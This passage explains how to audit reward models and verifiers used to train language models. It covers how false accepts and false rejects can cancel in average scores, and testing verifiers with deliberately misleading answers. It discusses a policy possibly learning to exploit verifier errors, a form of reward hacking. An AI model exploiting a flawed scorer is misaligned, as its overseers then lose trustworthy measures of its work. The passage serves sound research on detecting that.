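At the start, the training reward averages 0.20 and the trusted score 0.21. The averages are close even though the scorer rejects almost a fifth of right answers, because it also accepts enough wrong ones to nearly cancel the effect. By the end, the averages are 0.80 and 0.69. Since the two kinds of error can cancel, the tiny gap in the xVerify run shows that errors were not inflating the average reward, but not that there were few of them. Counting the errors requires comparing the two scores response by response.

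An audit of a reward model with continuous scores should sample the responses the correction would apply to, which are low-scored responses for a bonus and high-scored ones for a discount.

Even an accurate audit can't show whether the policy will learn to exploit an error, so Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing model-based verifiers with deliberately misleading answers. Those tests don't settle the question either. In a study by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a verifier that had not been fine-tuned often failed them, yet the policy did not exploit it. They suspect that a stronger policy might have exploited it.

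The trusted score can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20 per cent of the step labels in PRM800K. For open-ended requests, having several people rate the same responses would show how much of the apparent error is disagreement about what counts as good.
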